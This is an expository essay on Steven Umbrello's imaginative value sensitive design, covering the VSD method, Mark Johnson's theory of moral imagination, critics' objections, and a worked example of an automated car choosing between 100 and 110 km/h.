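# Steven Umbrello's Imaginative Value Sensitive Design

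## Value sensitive design and the problem Umbrello found in it

Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for building human values into a technology while it is being designed. Batya Friedman, who studies how people and computers interact at the University of Washington, began it with colleagues in the 1990s. Designers have since applied it to web browsers, heart implants, care robots and artificial intelligence. Imaginative value sensitive design (IVSD) is a proposal to revise the part of the method that deals with moral questions.

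The proposal comes from Steven Umbrello, a philosopher of technology who has served as managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In a profile for the podcast Machine Ethics, Umbrello reports mainly researching VSD, its philosophical foundation and its application to technologies such as AI.

Umbrello first developed the argument in *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* (2018), a master's dissertation of just under 8,000 words at the University of Edinburgh. *Science and Engineering Ethics* published the article version online on 11 April 2019, with an almost unchanged abstract, and then in print as Umbrello's *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* (2020). Some writers, including Umbrello, therefore date it to 2019.

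### How the method works

Value sensitive design (VSD) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use or handle a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. Friedman and Hendry's *Value Sensitive Design* (2019), the fullest account of the method by its founders, gives the example of a passenger having a loud, intimate mobile phone conversation on public transport. The caller is a direct stakeholder, and the person in the next seat is an indirect one. The neighbour loses the chance to be left alone, but may also benefit, since another passenger can phone for help in an emergency. The labels apply to roles, so if the neighbour then answers a call on their own phone, the two passengers swap roles.

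Designers who follow VSD carry out three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, they ask who is affected, which values are at stake and where those values conflict. For the phone, they would weigh the caller's wish to be reachable against the neighbour's wish for peace. They would also have to define their terms, because "privacy" could refer to the caller's secrets or the neighbour's quiet. Such definitions can change a project. Friedman and two colleagues, working on trust online, decided that people trust when they are vulnerable to harm from others and believe those others would not harm them. A report on computer security had used "trust" to mean that a system performs as expected, which does not involve goodwill.

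In an empirical investigation, designers study the people concerned. They might observe, interview or survey passengers, and compare what they do with what they say they do. In a technical investigation, designers study the device itself, either to see how its existing features help or hinder a value or to design new features. They might examine the effect of a loud default ringtone, for example, or design a vibrating alert.

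Umbrello says the empirical and technical work comes after designers have identified the stakeholders and their values. For Friedman and Hendry, a project may start with the conceptual, empirical or technical investigation, and designers should use what they learn in each to revise the others. Practice is closer to Umbrello's description. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied VSD to AI. Conceptual investigations appeared in 34 and all three kinds in 21, but only one study reported repeating any phase. Mistakes in the conceptual investigation, the only part Umbrello sets out to rebuild, matter more if designers rarely return to it.

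All this presupposes that a device can favour one value over another. Umbrello explains how by drawing on the philosopher Philip Brey, who holds that artifacts have "built-in tendencies to promote or demote the realization of particular values". On this account, a value in an object is a special kind of consequence that tends to follow from its use. A phone that rings loudly by default tends to disturb a quiet train carriage, whoever owns it. The owner can silence it, which is why Brey writes of "tendencies". Friedman and Hendry similarly write that features make a technology better suited to some activities and values than to others, but that designers never fully control how people use it. In *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design*, Umbrello therefore worries that if some values become apparent only in use, a designer can build in a biased one and not notice until people are using the product.

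As for which values to look for, Friedman and Hendry count as a value anything that people hold to be important in life, and give most weight to moral matters. That covers a great deal, so designers usually start from a list. Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn drew up one in 2003 with twelve entries:

- human welfare, ownership and property, privacy, and freedom from bias;
- universal usability (making everyone a successful user), trust, autonomy, and informed consent;
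- accountability, identity, calmness, and environmental sustainability.

Courtesy joined the list a few years later. Friedman and Kahn warned that the list was incomplete and that its entries overlapped. They also said that most of the entries, from human welfare to accountability, came out of two traditions in moral philosophy: deontology, which judges actions by duties, and consequentialism, which judges them by results. Umbrello later groups these traditions as "moral law theories" and blames them for VSD's troubles.

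The values on the list conflict with each other. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, compare them to threads in a spider's web, where touching one disturbs the rest. They ask designers to work with these tensions but give no general rule for ranking the values.

### Are the values universal?

A list of values drawn up in Seattle may not suit people in Kigali or Seoul. Cociancig and Heuer trace three positions that VSD's founders have taken on whether values are universal. In the early 2000s, Friedman and Kahn were vaguely permissive about universal values. Later, Friedman and colleagues were certain that at least some values are universal. By 2019, Friedman and Hendry had retreated to saying that VSD "does not articulate a definitive answer".

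The retreat was partial, because in the same passage Friedman and Hendry add that the theory nudges designers towards human well-being, dignity and justice, which they call "values of a universal nature". The nudge comes from the procedure, which requires designers to consider indirect stakeholders and face conflicts between different groups' values. They soon have to ask whose harm matters more and why.

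Umbrello argues that VSD treats its core values as universal on weak grounds. *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* attributes to Friedman the view that values look different from one society to the next, but that close analysis shows these differences to be variations on the same underlying value. Umbrello calls this view contentious and thinks VSD cannot work well across cultures while it depends on it. He draws mainly on Friedman's 1997 collection of essays and her 2003 chapter with Kahn, and his reading of them is reasonable. But Friedman and Hendry's book, which came out some weeks after Umbrello's paper went online, takes a less firm position than the one he criticizes.

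Part of the charge was weak even before that. In a footnote, Umbrello distinguishes universalism, the view that moral values hold whatever the culture, from absolutism, which concerns actions that are right or wrong in themselves. He then says in the main text that VSD's theorists affirm both. Absolutism is hard to find in a method whose founders decline to choose an ethical theory. Friedman and Hendry leave that choice to each project, and they cite with approval one designer who used care ethics for hospital robots and another who used just war theory for a missile interface. Some moral philosophers find their notion of value too thin to guide anyone, while researchers who work closely with particular communities find it too universal.

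### Biased intuitions and the double reversal test

Before turning to moral imagination, Umbrello saw a different problem in value sensitive design. In *The moral psychology of value sensitive design*, published in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, Umbrello (2018) argued that the values designers collect from stakeholders come mostly from intuition, which is easily biased.

The argument relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that people reach moral verdicts quickly and find reasons afterwards. In his best-known illustration, people who hear a story of safe, consensual incest feel at once that it is wrong, then struggle to explain why. If moral judgement works this way, whatever distorts the first reaction also distorts the value that a designer writes down. The problem is worse with new technology. Umbrello cites work by Lucius Caviola and colleagues in which cognitive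 biases seem to push people towards rejecting drugs and devices that would improve human thinking. Another writer, Klein, argues that evolution never equipped people with intuitions for complicated machines, and suggests imagining a technology as a person and asking how that person would behave.

One response would be to give VSD a firmer moral theory. Aimee van Wynsberghe had done something like this by grounding the design of care robots in the values of care. Umbrello objects that designers would then have to rework the method for each new technology, and argues that the search for objective or universal values is doubtful and unnecessary. He thinks it is enough to reduce bias in the intuitions people already have, and argues that designers should add debiasing tests to their conceptual investigations.

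Umbrello presents the double reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published in 2006. It targets status quo bias, the habit of preferring things as they are because they are that way. Bostrom and Ord's example is about raising people's cognitive ability.

1. Suppose average ability stands at 100 and a safe treatment would raise it permanently to 105. Many people say no.
2. Now suppose that a hazardous chemical is about to lower everyone's ability by 5. The same treatment would cancel the damage and hold the average at 100. Most people, including many who refused before, now say yes.
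3. Years later the effects of the chemical are about to wear off. If nobody does anything, the average will climb to 105. Should people reverse the treatment to stay at 100? Hardly anyone thinks so.

The population ends up at 105, treated and free of the poison, which is the state people rejected at the start. The test works because "the status quo" has two meanings. It can mean the present level, which people must intervene to keep in the second step. It can also mean whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which in the third step leads to the higher level. Someone who accepts the treatment in the second step and refuses to undo it in the third, but still rejects it in the first, needs to explain why. If they have no explanation, their original "no" probably expressed a preference for the familiar.

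However, a person might explain these answers by saying that the risks of an unfamiliar treatment are worth taking to prevent brain damage but not to gain a bonus. By the third step the population has already taken those risks, so keeping the gain adds no further risk. The test cannot show that this person should change the answer. It can only reveal the reason for it, which is still useful to a designer trying to learn what stakeholders care about.

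It is less clear how far the test would help in ordinary design, because it needs a quantity that can go up or down and an obvious default. Cognitive ability offers both, but courtesy, trust and the peace of a railway carriage do not fit as easily. Umbrello does not try the test on a real project and leaves it to later research to match tests to technologies. The 2018 paper also concedes the harder problem that designers are at least as prone to bias as the public. They would therefore have to apply the tests to themselves, and a tool that works on one group may work less well on the other.

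Umbrello called the remedy "ad hoc" from the start. The 2018 paper proposes, in a single sentence among its suggestions for further research, that theories of moral imagination might strengthen how designers investigate values. That sentence cites works including a study that used scenarios to anticipate moral questions about nanotechnology experiments on humans, but it does not cite Mark Johnson, the philosopher whose theory the later paper relies on.

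*Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* still calls the debiasing proposal "ad hoc" and says that the danger of building in biased values "lingers nonetheless". In 2018 Umbrello assumed that bias obscures stakeholders' authentic values and that a good test could uncover them. The later paper makes a more basic criticism, that VSD has the wrong idea of what values are and how people reason about them, and no test of individual intuitions would correct that.

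### Two meanings of "moral imagination"

Friedman and Hendry's book, which came out the same spring as Umbrello's work, is subtitled *Shaping Technology with Moral Imagination*, but their idea differs from his. Friedman and Hendry mean something that people do while designing. They write that imagination can be moral when people use it to picture what makes for good lives and good societies, for humans and for other living creatures. They want designers to practise this alongside their technical imagination.

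Umbrello reviewed the book that July in *Values, Imagination, and Praxis* (Umbrello, 2019). He praises it as an "unquestionably practical resource" but complains that the table of contents lists chapters without their subsections. His more serious complaint is that Friedman and Hendry mention VSD's critics without engaging them "in any substantive way". He names the foundation of values as one of the neglected issues and cites the imagination paper among the works that had already addressed such issues. He never discusses what the book means by moral imagination, although the phrase appears on the book's cover.

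The Value Sensitive Design Lab at the University of Washington has announced a second edition for 2026, which keeps the same subtitle and so the phrase. It will have 40 per cent new material, including some new theory, and 22 methods instead of 17. One of the added methods, Metaphor Cards, sounds closer to Johnson's interests, though the lab does not connect it to Johnson or Umbrello in the announcement.

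Johnson's theory of moral imagination holds that people judge right and wrong by means of typical examples, ways of framing a situation, metaphors and stories, whether or not they are designing anything and whether or not they reason well. Umbrello needs this claim, which is stronger than anything Friedman and Hendry's version of moral imagination requires. A designer who believes that morality consists of rules could use their version to picture good lives without giving up that belief, but if Johnson is right, the designer has misunderstood what moral thinking is.

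## The philosophical argument for moral imagination

Umbrello's case against VSD starts from Johnson's account of how people think. In *Moral Imagination* (1993), Johnson drew on cognitive science to argue that imagination is essential to moral deliberation. He was opposing a Western tradition in which universal moral laws are derived from reason. The moral law theories that Umbrello criticises belong to that tradition. His main examples are utilitarianism, under which people should do whatever produces the most well-being, and Kantian ethics, under which they should act only on principles that everyone could follow.

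In the dissertation version of *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design*, Umbrello set out the argument in six steps:

1. VSD draws on moral law theories.
2. Moral law theories do not describe human thinking accurately.
3. Good design for humans requires an accurate description of human thinking.
4. Therefore VSD, as it stands, is an inadequate guide to responsible innovation.
5. Moral imagination theory does describe human thinking accurately.
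6. Therefore VSD would become a more accurate guide by adopting moral imagination theory.

Umbrello left the numbered steps out of the journal article but kept the reasoning. In both texts he explains Johnson's theory through four elements: prototypes, prejudgments, metaphor and narrative.

### How people reason, according to Johnson

On the traditional account, a concept has a definition that every instance must meet. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man. Johnson holds that people organise many concepts, including moral ones such as harm and justice, around prototypes, or typical examples. Umbrello gives the example of love, which people learn about from dating, from being close to someone and then apart, and from physical affection. But love is not limited to those experiences. A man who visits his wife when she no longer recognises him may love her, though their relationship now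 has little in common with the prototype.

Umbrello thinks moral rules sum up what people have learned from typical cases, or prototypes, and work well enough for those. He thinks the rules fail in peripheral cases, which make up much of everyday moral life and which new technology keeps producing. People then have to stretch a moral concept to cover these cases, often with a metaphor. Over time, the stretching changes the prototype too, a process Umbrello calls moral growth.

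Prejudgments are the assumptions people bring to a situation before they judge it. Umbrello imagines that doctors use experimental nanorobots to deliver drugs to a terminally ill patient without consent, and the patient dies. Someone who sees this as an abuse of medical power may respond differently from someone who sees a compassionate last attempt at rescue. Umbrello concludes that people need to examine their prejudgments.

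For metaphor, he borrows Johnson's account of how people talk about good deeds as if they were keeping accounts. Johnson describes five patterns of moral accounting, which he calls schemas, and Umbrello reproduces the one for reciprocation. Suppose Ana (A) spends a Saturday helping Ben (B) move house:

- **Event:** A gives something good to B. Ana gives Ben her Saturday.
- **Judgement:** B owes something good to A. Ben is in Ana's debt.
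- **Expectation:** B should give something good to A. Ben ought to do something for Ana.
- **Moral inferences:** B has an obligation to give, and A has a right to receive.
- **Monetary inference:** B pays A with something of equal price. Dinner might cover it, but a biscuit would not.

For example, someone who says "I'm deeply indebted to you" has reached a conclusion about duties and rights by thinking about money, without consulting a moral law.

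Umbrello's fourth element is narrative. He quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued in *The Fragility of Goodness* that Greek tragedies teach something that philosophers' short examples cannot, because the characters and the audience have to search for the morally important features that a textbook dilemma picks out in advance. Umbrello adds that people develop their moral understanding by imagining themselves in a character's place and criticising the character's choices. He allows that moral rules capture a small but important outline of moral life.

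### A limited relativism

If people reach moral conclusions through metaphors, and several metaphors fit the same situation, then several courses of action may be defensible and no universal law will determine which one to take. Umbrello accepts that this is "a very restricted and limited form" of relativism. He thinks shared biology, culture and institutions limit how people can understand a situation. Because all humans have similar bodies, some metaphors may exist in every culture and give people from different moral traditions a way to talk to each other.

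These limits restrict what people are likely to believe, but they don't seem to help answer a critic of relativism, who wants to know whether some of those beliefs are mistaken.

Umbrello's position also resembles the one he criticizes. He objects to Friedman's view that values which differ between societies may be variations on a shared value. He then suggests that moral metaphors, which also differ between societies, may have a universal basis, and that researchers could find "potential contenders for univocal morals" by studying them. He is looking for something universal in ways of thinking instead of in values, but he still needs evidence that it exists. He concedes at the end of the dissertation that the proposal "remains conceptual and extrapolative" until researchers find out which prototypes different cultures share.

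### Does VSD depend on moral law theories?

The claim that VSD draws on moral law theories is only partly true. Friedman and Kahn took most of their list of values from deontology and consequentialism, but designers can take privacy from a moral tradition without applying that tradition's rules. Unlike utilitarianism, VSD offers no principle for trading privacy against safety.

The argument needs the stronger claim, which Umbrello makes at the end of the dissertation, that methods like VSD "rely exclusively" on moral law theories from Anglo-American philosophy. Van Wynsberghe's care robots, designed around care ethics, are a counterexample. Umbrello himself soon took a different view, agreeing with VSD's critics in *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design* (2020) that VSD does not adhere to any particular moral law theory.

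### From how people think to how they should think

Even if VSD did rely on these theories, evidence that people do not think like utilitarians would not refute utilitarianism. Many utilitarians offer their principle as a standard for judging actions and do not expect anyone to calculate before acting. Similarly, the fact that most people are bad at estimating probabilities does not refute probability theory.

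An accurate description of how people reason about morality can include bad reasoning. If Ben never asked for help, Ana arguably has no right to dinner, even if the reciprocation schema implies that she does. A company that offers a free app and then asks for personal data in return may be relying on the same schema. People need some standard besides the metaphor to decide when to resist it.

Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, raised a similar objection to Friedman's claims about universal values. Even if data established that people everywhere hold a value, they wrote, it would not follow that people should hold it. Designers who assume otherwise risk committing the naturalistic fallacy. The objection seems to apply equally to Umbrello, who replaces facts about what people value with facts about how they reason.

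Johnson has a partial answer. He wants a morality "fit for actual human beings", and a theory that required thinking no human could do would be of little use. But this rules out only theories that require impossible thinking, and people can follow many rules that do not come naturally to them.

The claim that good design needs an accurate account of human thinking can be read more modestly. Designers interview people about their values, and they may misunderstand the answers if they have the wrong idea of how people think. For example, when a courier says that a delivery company "owes" its workers something, the interviewer should find out what kind of debt the courier means. On this reading, the argument plausibly shows that an accurate account would help designers who use VSD learn what people value, but it might not help them decide what to build.

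Umbrello's argument also requires that Johnson describe moral thinking correctly, which other researchers dispute. Bownds (2014), in *The origins of morality*, excerpts Les Beldo's review of Johnson's later book, *Morality for Humans* (2014). Beldo names Marc Hauser, Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt among researchers who posit an innate mental faculty specifically for morality. Johnson thinks it far more likely that people handle moral problems with many mental systems they already had. Umbrello cites Haidt's work on innate moral intuitions to support his account of narrative, but does not discuss this disagreement.

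A reviewer of *Morality for Humans* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sides with Johnson on psychology. The findings the reviewer considers well supported are that people act mostly from habit and that they hold many values that often conflict. But Johnson shares these with the American philosopher John Dewey, and someone could accept them and still doubt that moral reasoning depends on metaphor.

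### Can rules handle unusual cases?

Umbrello's main objection to moral rules is that people cannot extend them to peripheral cases. Philosophers who favour principles have ways of doing this, including what Jacobs and Huldtgren describe as specification, which means spelling out when, how and to whom an abstract principle applies. In the nanorobot case, a hospital could begin with the principle that doctors need consent. It could then extend the principle to emergencies by adding that doctors may treat an unconscious patient if nobody can speak for the patient and the patient has not refused in advance.

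Johnson could reply that somebody had to think of the exception, and that no rule told them which details mattered. That seems right, and Kant himself held that people need judgement to apply rules and that further rules cannot supply it. But then imagination is part of following rules well, and Umbrello has not shown that imagination should replace rules.

Imagination may need principles in turn. Jacobs and Huldtgren discuss methods for settling hard cases by comparing them with familiar ones, much as Umbrello wants people to extend a prototype. Following the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, they argue that such comparisons require a norm to determine which similarities matter. A nanorobot is like a pill because it delivers a drug, and like an implant because it is a machine inside the body, but neither similarity is enough to determine what the doctors had to tell the patient.

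Describing the case in two ways also doesn't show which description is right. Both could be, since doctors can act from compassion and still wrong a patient by not asking for consent. Much depends on facts that Umbrello leaves out, such as whether the patient was conscious and whether the doctors wanted data for a trial. A design team that examined its prejudgments might look for those facts, but it would still have to decide how much consent matters, and Umbrello does not explain how.

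### Johnson's replies

Like Haidt, Johnson accepts that people often judge first and find reasons afterwards. But he thinks they can also use a slower process, imagining different courses of action and looking for the one that best reconciles their conflicting values. They may revise their goals along the way, so he thinks they are doing more than working out how to get what they already want. He treats principles as hypotheses, which people test by acting on them and seeing how well they resolve the problem. For example, if doctors acted on the "rescue" description of the nanorobot case and patients began to avoid the hospital, the hospital would have a reason to drop that description.

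The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who has defended a similar approach to ethics, thinks this test permits too much. The reviewer's example is Anwar Congo, a gangster who led death squads in Indonesia in 1965–66. Congo gained satisfaction, social respect and wealth from killing. His principles worked well for him, so it is hard to see how Johnson could call them unreasonable.

Johnson's best answer is probably his ideal of conscientiousness, which is that people should consider as wide a range of conflicting ends and values as they can. The reviewer objects that Johnson gives no plausible argument that conscientiousness is built into all moral deliberation. If it is instead one more principle to test in practice, Congo can reject it because it does not suit him. The reviewer suspects that Johnson could find a satisfactory response but says the book does not contain one.

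Design teams can face a much milder version of this problem. A product may please its buyers, its manufacturer and everyone at the design meeting while harming people who were not there. The team would then feel no conflict to resolve. VSD's instruction to consider indirect stakeholders gives some protection against this. Umbrello keeps that instruction, but it works as a general rule about whose interests count, which Johnson's theory does not seem to provide.

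### Too much moral theory, or too little?

Umbrello argued that VSD relied too heavily on traditional moral theories, but other critics complained that it had no moral theory. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2010 that VSD gives designers no method for telling "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren agreed, and added that designers without a theory cannot justify favouring one conflicting value over another.

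Jacobs and Huldtgren prefer what they call mid-level theories, which consist of several principles for a particular field. One example is Beauchamp and Childress's approach to medical ethics. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it. Jacobs and Huldtgren do not recommend applying utilitarianism or Kantian ethics directly, because they think the central principles of both are often too abstract to settle a practical question. They argue that people who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree on mid-level principles. For instance, a utilitarian and a Kantian may both accept that medical researchers should respect autonomy. The theory should also be simple enough for a design team to use without an expert in ethics.

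Suppose a family wants to install a camera in the flat of an elderly father, who dislikes the idea. A team that followed Jacobs and Huldtgren might start from respect for autonomy and specify that nobody may film the father without his agreement while he can decide for himself, a decision it could defend in public. A team that followed Umbrello might ask how the family pictures care. If they picture watching over a small child, that could explain why the father feels insulted, and the team might think of a device he would accept. If no such device existed, the principle of autonomy would settle whose wishes should win and the family's picture of care would not, although Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people specify and weigh principles differently.

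Manders-Huits, and Jacobs and Huldtgren, seem to describe VSD more accurately than Umbrello does, because VSD's founders borrowed values from traditional theories without adopting those theories' arguments for them.

Critics have continued to call for a firmer foundation for VSD. Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, combined VSD with Nussbaum's theory that every human being should have access to ten central capabilities. Umbrello had also drawn on Nussbaum, using her work on tragedy to show the limits of moral rules. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) repeats the complaint that VSD is poorly equipped to separate ethical values from user preferences.

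Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, classified 18 design approaches and 13 critiques by the strength of their moral commitments. They rated VSD as weak. They gave Jacobs and Huldtgren's 2018 paper the same rating because, although Jacobs and Huldtgren called for an ethical theory, they did not commit to a particular one either.

### Umbrello's reply on virtues

Donia and Shaw rated virtuous practice design as a strong approach. Reijers and Gordijn (2019) proposed it as an alternative to VSD in *Moving from value sensitive design to virtuous practice design*. It is based on virtue ethics, which concerns the character traits people need to live well. Designers would collect stories from people who make, use or regulate a technology, and assess the practices in those stories by virtues such as empathy and justice. They would then recommend changes to training and regulation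 as well as to the technology. Reijers and Gordijn applied this to military drones, and suggested giving pilots a legal right to object to certain orders if they could justify the objection in court.

Umbrello replied that VSD could already do most of this. He called it a strength that designers can combine VSD with any moral theory. He also pointed out that its methods already include stories, such as value scenarios, which are short narratives about how people might use a technology and what could follow. His point about stories is convincing, but he is less fair when he complains that the drone proposals are too general for engineers, since Reijers and Gordijn wanted to change laws and training as well as machines. In *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025) later showed that virtue ethics can produce specific designs. They identified seven design patterns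 for social media that fit Catholic Social Teaching, and most of the 24 technology professionals and researchers they interviewed responded well to them.

The reply is hard to reconcile with *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design*, in which Umbrello told designers to abandon the idea of a core set of values. In the reply, he defended VSD by citing its commitment to universal values such as justice. He also listed imaginative VSD among the "established VSD methods", although he had described his own version as "cursory and speculative".

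### From moral imagination to Lonergan

Three years later, in *From Subjectivity to Objectivity*, Umbrello (2023) argued that VSD needed a philosophical foundation after all, and proposed to find one in the work of Bernard Lonergan, a Canadian Jesuit philosopher and theologian. Lonergan held that people come to know the world by first having experiences, then looking for patterns that make sense of them, and finally judging whether their understanding is correct. He saw self-knowledge as part of objectivity, because people become more objective by noticing their own biases and questioning their assumptions. As Umbrello presents him, Lonergan thought that people could discover moral principles by the same process, and that these principles are objective facts rather than cultural norms.

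Umbrello says that VSD often begins by identifying stakeholders and then tries to balance their interests. On Lonergan's view, designers should instead start with a firm grasp of what is good and then build technology that reflects it. A team designing medical equipment, for instance, would give the autonomy and dignity of health workers the same weight as the safety and well-being of patients.

In his dissertation, Umbrello said that moral imagination theory required people to give up "any conception of objective moral absolutes". By 2023 he was defending objective moral principles and, like Manders-Huits before him, criticising VSD for lacking a clear ethical framework. He did not discuss Johnson or explain why he had changed his mind.

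Umbrello still wants designers to examine their own assumptions, consider other points of view and pay attention to culture and history. Lonergan also treats objectivity as a continuing process of inquiry that is always open to correction, so his view is closer to Johnson's than the phrase "objective facts" suggests. A designer could perhaps use metaphors and stories to discover what is objectively good, though Umbrello does not try to combine the two theories. He acknowledges that designers would need to learn Lonergan's philosophy and might force one ethical framework on a project. He had similarly criticized VSD in 2018 for using one philosophical tradition to design technology for many cultures.

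## The seven-step procedure and its application to autonomous vehicles

Umbrello begins his revision of VSD by asking designers to change how they think about values in two ways. First, they should give up the idea of a core set of values and assume that people everywhere share basic ways of thinking, rather than values such as privacy. Second, they should treat each value as belonging to a culture, continuing to develop, and understood through metaphor, narrative and metonymy (letting one thing stand for a related thing, as when "wheels" means a car). Umbrello says this fits VSD's own aims of flexibility and self-examination.

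Designers who give up VSD's list of values lose their usual starting point, and shared ways of thinking do not obviously replace it. For example, a team that knows people everywhere reason with metaphors could still forget to ask about privacy.

### Seven steps and seven tools

Umbrello keeps the basic steps of the conceptual investigation and adds a question or task, which he calls an imaginative tool, or iTool, to each. The dissertation version of *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* gives only the steps and the tools. For the journal version, he added applications to autonomous vehicles at four of the steps. One application refers to moral overload, in which people face several moral demands and cannot meet them all.

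| Step | Imaginative tool | Application to autonomous vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Determine the project's and designers' values | Identify the prototypes involved in the project | None |
| 2. Identify direct and indirect stakeholders | Identify the moral traditions they may belong to | Check for moral overload between traditions, for example in balancing mobility, safety and legality |
| 3. Determine benefits and harms | Find a definition of benefits and harms, based on experience, that all the groups involved can accept in practice | None |
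| 4. Identify potential values | Identify prototypes | None |
| 5. Write working definitions of the values | Work out how peripheral forms of a value grow out of its prototype in a given culture | Ask how users practise mobility, and how that conflicts with safety and legality |
| 6. Identify value conflicts | Ask whether a conflict arises within one moral tradition or because two traditions cannot be compared | Look for design requirements that satisfy opposing values without a rigid moral theory |
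| 7. Use heuristic tools when asking stakeholders about values | Ask whether the tools work across societies, and whether they deal with prototypes or peripheral cases | Watch for designers' own biases and use suitable debiasing tests |

The tools for steps 1 and 4 are almost identical, and Umbrello gives no example of either. Metaphor and narrative, which take up much of his argument for Johnson's theory, do not appear in any of the seven tools.

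### A car on a 100 km/h road

Umbrello mentions the conflict between mobility, safety and legality but does not work through it. Suppose a team must decide how fast an automated car should travel on a road where the limit is 100 km/h and the traffic moves at 110. Umbrello supplies the three values and the tools, but the road, the speeds and the answers below are not his.

Driving at 110 km/h instead of 100 would cut a 50-kilometre trip from 30 minutes to a little over 27, but it would be illegal and would give the car 21 per cent more kinetic energy in a crash. If the car travelled at a legal 100 km/h, a driver approaching from behind at 110 would close a 50-metre gap in 18 seconds and then have to brake or overtake.

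The team starts with its own values and prototypes. One engineer may think of good driving as what a candidate does in a driving test, never exceeding the speed limit, while another may think of a taxi driver who blends in with the traffic. They would choose different speeds before discussing any moral question. The tool could therefore help them notice why they disagree, but not decide which picture to prefer.

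Next, the team lists the stakeholders and their moral traditions. The passengers are direct stakeholders, while other drivers and people who live beside the road are indirect ones. Some may think people should obey the speed limit because it is the law, and others only because it prevents injuries. Umbrello's tool would bring out this difference early, which is useful. But he does not explain how to recognise a moral tradition, so it is unclear whether the commuters' shared habit of driving at 110 on this road counts as one.

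### Who counts as a stakeholder?

The team also has to decide who counts as a stakeholder. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, argue that VSD's definition of a stakeholder is both too wide and too narrow. They read VSD as requiring designers to value the perspectives of direct and indirect stakeholders only.

Ajmani and colleagues' test case is software that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The stakeholders include the judge and the owner of a for-profit prison, who would earn more if the software overestimated the risk and judges sent more people to prison. Ajmani and colleagues think most people would balk at giving this owner a say in the design.

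A legislator, by contrast, may make policy about the software without using it or feeling its effects. Someone could object that the software does affect legislators, because unhappy voters may remove them. To avoid this objection, Ajmani and colleagues imagine a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth elected but who lives light years away and has no stake in what happens here. They think designers should plausibly consider the alien's view because the election was legitimate, yet VSD's definition excludes the alien.

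As a remedy, Ajmani and colleagues borrow a rule from management research, under which designers value the perspectives only of people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, who is not a client. It is less clear that the rule includes the alien. Winning an election gives the alien authority over policy, which is different from being owed something, and Ajmani and colleagues do not argue that one implies the other. They also test a rule from critical race theory that gives priority to marginalised groups, which would put a defendant from a racial minority ahead of the prison owner.

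The prison owner is perhaps a weaker counterexample than it seems, since designers can find out what someone stands to gain without giving that interest any weight. Still, VSD lets designers decide whose views matter most, and Umbrello does not change this. On the 100 km/h road, the owner of a repair garage is an indirect stakeholder because he earns more when there are more crashes. The officials who set the limit may never drive there. Asking about moral traditions does not help the team decide how much the views of either should count, because it must first decide whose traditions to examine.

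### A definition of harm that everyone accepts

Step 3 is probably the hardest to complete. Everyone on the road would agree that an injury is a harm, but residents may also count noise, passengers a missed train, and the police any breach of the speed limit. A definition that covered only injuries would leave out these other concerns. A broader one, such as "anything that sets back someone's interests", might win agreement, but both speeds would cause harm under it, and the team would have no way to compare them.

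Umbrello does not say what to do if a group refuses to agree. If every group must accept the definition, drivers who like to travel at 110 could veto any definition that counts the extra risk they impose on others. If the team overrules them, it needs a reason, which the tool does not provide.

The step also seems to bring back a shared value soon after Umbrello tells designers to stop assuming any. He could fairly reply that the people involved in a project need to agree only with each other, and only well enough to proceed.

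### From definitions to a speed

Step 4 takes little work here, because Umbrello has already named the values. The team only needs a typical example of each. It might choose a commuter who gets to work on time for mobility, and someone racing through a town for breaking a speed limit.

Step 5 extends these examples to less typical cases, where the tools seem most useful. For a blind passenger who could not otherwise make the trip alone, mobility may mean independence, and three minutes hardly matter. A driver who does 110 along with everyone else is breaking the law, but few people would equate that driver with the racer. If interviews showed that most passengers wanted to arrive without effort and did not mind arriving slightly later, the conflict between mobility and legality would shrink.

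Step 6 deals with the conflicts that remain. One person may believe in both obeying the law and not endangering others, and feel torn if the two require different speeds. Two people may disagree because one thinks the speed limit is binding in itself and the other treats it as advice. Umbrello asks designers to tell these situations apart but doesn't say what they should do differently in each.

Umbrello does advise designers to look for designs that satisfy opposing values. The car could stay in the slow lane at 100 and leave a larger gap in front. Umbrello's own example is transparency, which he treats as a way to support or limit other values rather than as an end in itself. So the car might tell its passengers why it is staying at 100, while the company keeps some of its code private.

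If the slow lane also moves at 110, the team has to choose between keeping up with traffic and obeying the speed limit. Traffic research could help establish which speed is safer. But even if 110 turned out to be slightly safer, the team would still have to decide whether a small gain in safety justifies building a car that breaks the law, and none of the tools addresses that. Umbrello accepts that several actions may be defensible in such cases, so he may not see this as a fault, but the company still has to ship a car that does one of them.

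In step 7, the team checks for bias in the values it has collected. It could ask people who want the car to match traffic at 110 whether they would also want it to match traffic at 90 when the road ahead is clear. Those who say no may care more about speed than about keeping pace with other cars. Step 7 seems late for this check, since the team has relied on what people say they value from step 3 onwards. It would do better to use the debiasing tests earlier, or to repeat the earlier steps.

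### Programmed dilemmas and learned driving

Umbrello chose autonomous vehicles partly because he saw them as forerunners of more advanced autonomous technologies. Much of the debate at the time concerned life-and-death dilemmas, in which a car can save some people only by harming others. One proposal was to add hardware that would pass the decision, and the responsibility for it, to the driver. Umbrello objects that such approaches require engineers to program strict responses to prototypical cases, and that any response they choose leaves some moral demands unmet. He grants that these approaches have practical uses, since companies are putting the cars on the road anyway.

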